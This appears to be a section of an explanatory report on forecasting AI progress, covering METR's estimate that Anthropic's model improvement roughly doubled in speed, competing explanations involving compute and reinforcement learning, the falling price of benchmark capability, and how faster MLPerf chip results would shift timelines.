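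Some of the best evidence comes from an investigation inside Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff worked there from August to October 2026, interviewed employees about 15 times and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise them. By METR's main estimate, scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5–2.8). Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

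In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted, in METR's words, "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but gives AI less of the credit. He uses a simple model in which research needs both labour, human or AI, and compute for experiments:

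software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Without more compute, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double its pace. Doubling both labour and compute would also double its pace, but labour would account for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Multiplying METR's figure of 80% by 55% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

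A more basic objection to METR's explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had achieved earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. The smaller estimate for all developers fits this explanation, and METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025. METR may have seen private evidence against this explanation, but the public figures do not rule it out.

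The explanation matters because AI labour could keep growing, while a company can catch up with a rival's training method only once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that no bottleneck had yet appeared and concludes that AI systems could take over AI research within a year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Epoch AI has tested whether leading models can automate AI research, and Stewart summarises the answer as "not yet".

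Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed rules out the view that a lack of compute for experiments would stop AI labour from helping much. The doubling does not show what would happen if AI labour grew a hundredfold. By Tadepalli's formula, a hundred times the labour with the same compute would make progress about 13 times as fast, but researchers might reach a hard limit long before that, once every chip was running a worthwhile experiment.

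### The falling price of a given capability

Progress also makes existing capabilities cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, then fitted:

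ln(price) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

The coefficient c measures how fast the price changes for models of equal performance. Counting all the tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per answer. The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. With all models included, prices fell only about half as fast.

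To separate the causes of falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can download and serve. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them, so a fall in those prices mostly reflects better technology. They divided the yearly fall in open-model prices by the improvement in hardware prices, about 1.3× a year, which left roughly 3× a year for algorithms. The rest of the overall fall would come from competition and other commercial causes.

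| Cause | If prices fall 5× a year | If prices fall 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Algorithms | 3× | 3× |
| Competition and other causes | 1.3× | 2.6× |

Hardware's share on a logarithmic scale is then between 11% and 16%, close to its share of effective compute. This may be too low, because the calculation uses chips' peak speed per dollar, and new chips have improved more at inference than in peak speed because of larger memories and faster links. The figure for algorithms also includes better serving software, which in MLPerf raised the output of the same chips by 1.7 to 2.8 times in seven months.

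Rates of decline varied widely around the average. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, but the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. For a software engineering test, Gundlach and colleagues had just 21 prices, too few to rule out no progress. A later Epoch AI study found a faster decline of 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year. Stewart says this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

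Users do not necessarily spend less as a result. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed level or rose, because the models were larger and generated more tokens. Developers and customers have mostly used cheaper computation to get better answers.

### What would a faster MLPerf result change?

A new training record would change a forecast of AI capability only if it showed that computation per dollar or per watt was higher than the forecaster had assumed. A record set by using more chips is not evidence of that. A record due to software tuned for one benchmark would matter only if the same improvements helped with other models.

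Suppose the next generation of chips turned out to be twice as fast per dollar in MLPerf, when forecasters had expected 1.5 times. Once a developer had replaced its hardware, its training runs would have a third more compute than expected. With effective compute growing 30-fold a year, that is worth about one month of progress:

ln(1.33) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.08 years

At ninefold growth, the slowest in the range above, it would be worth about seven weeks. For comparison, 机器之心 reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A company's decision to delay training can therefore affect its schedule as much as a surprisingly good chip.

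A lasting change would have a larger effect. If performance per dollar doubled every year instead of rising 49%, effective compute would grow about 40-fold a year, and capabilities that now seem three years away would arrive roughly three months sooner.

These calculations leave out the value of chips for research. Under Tadepalli's formula, a third more compute for experiments would speed up software progress by 14%, raising a sixfold yearly gain in algorithms to almost eightfold. Hardware would then matter more than its 12% share suggests, although the formula's exponent of 0.45 is assumed, not measured.

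Better chips would also matter more if spending stopped growing. If algorithms still gave the same sixfold gain, hardware's share of growth would rise from 12% to 18%. It would rise further if some of those algorithms needed larger training runs to be effective. If the electricity supply were fixed, MLPerf's power measurements would be a better guide than its training times, because they show how much more computation a data centre could do with the same supply.
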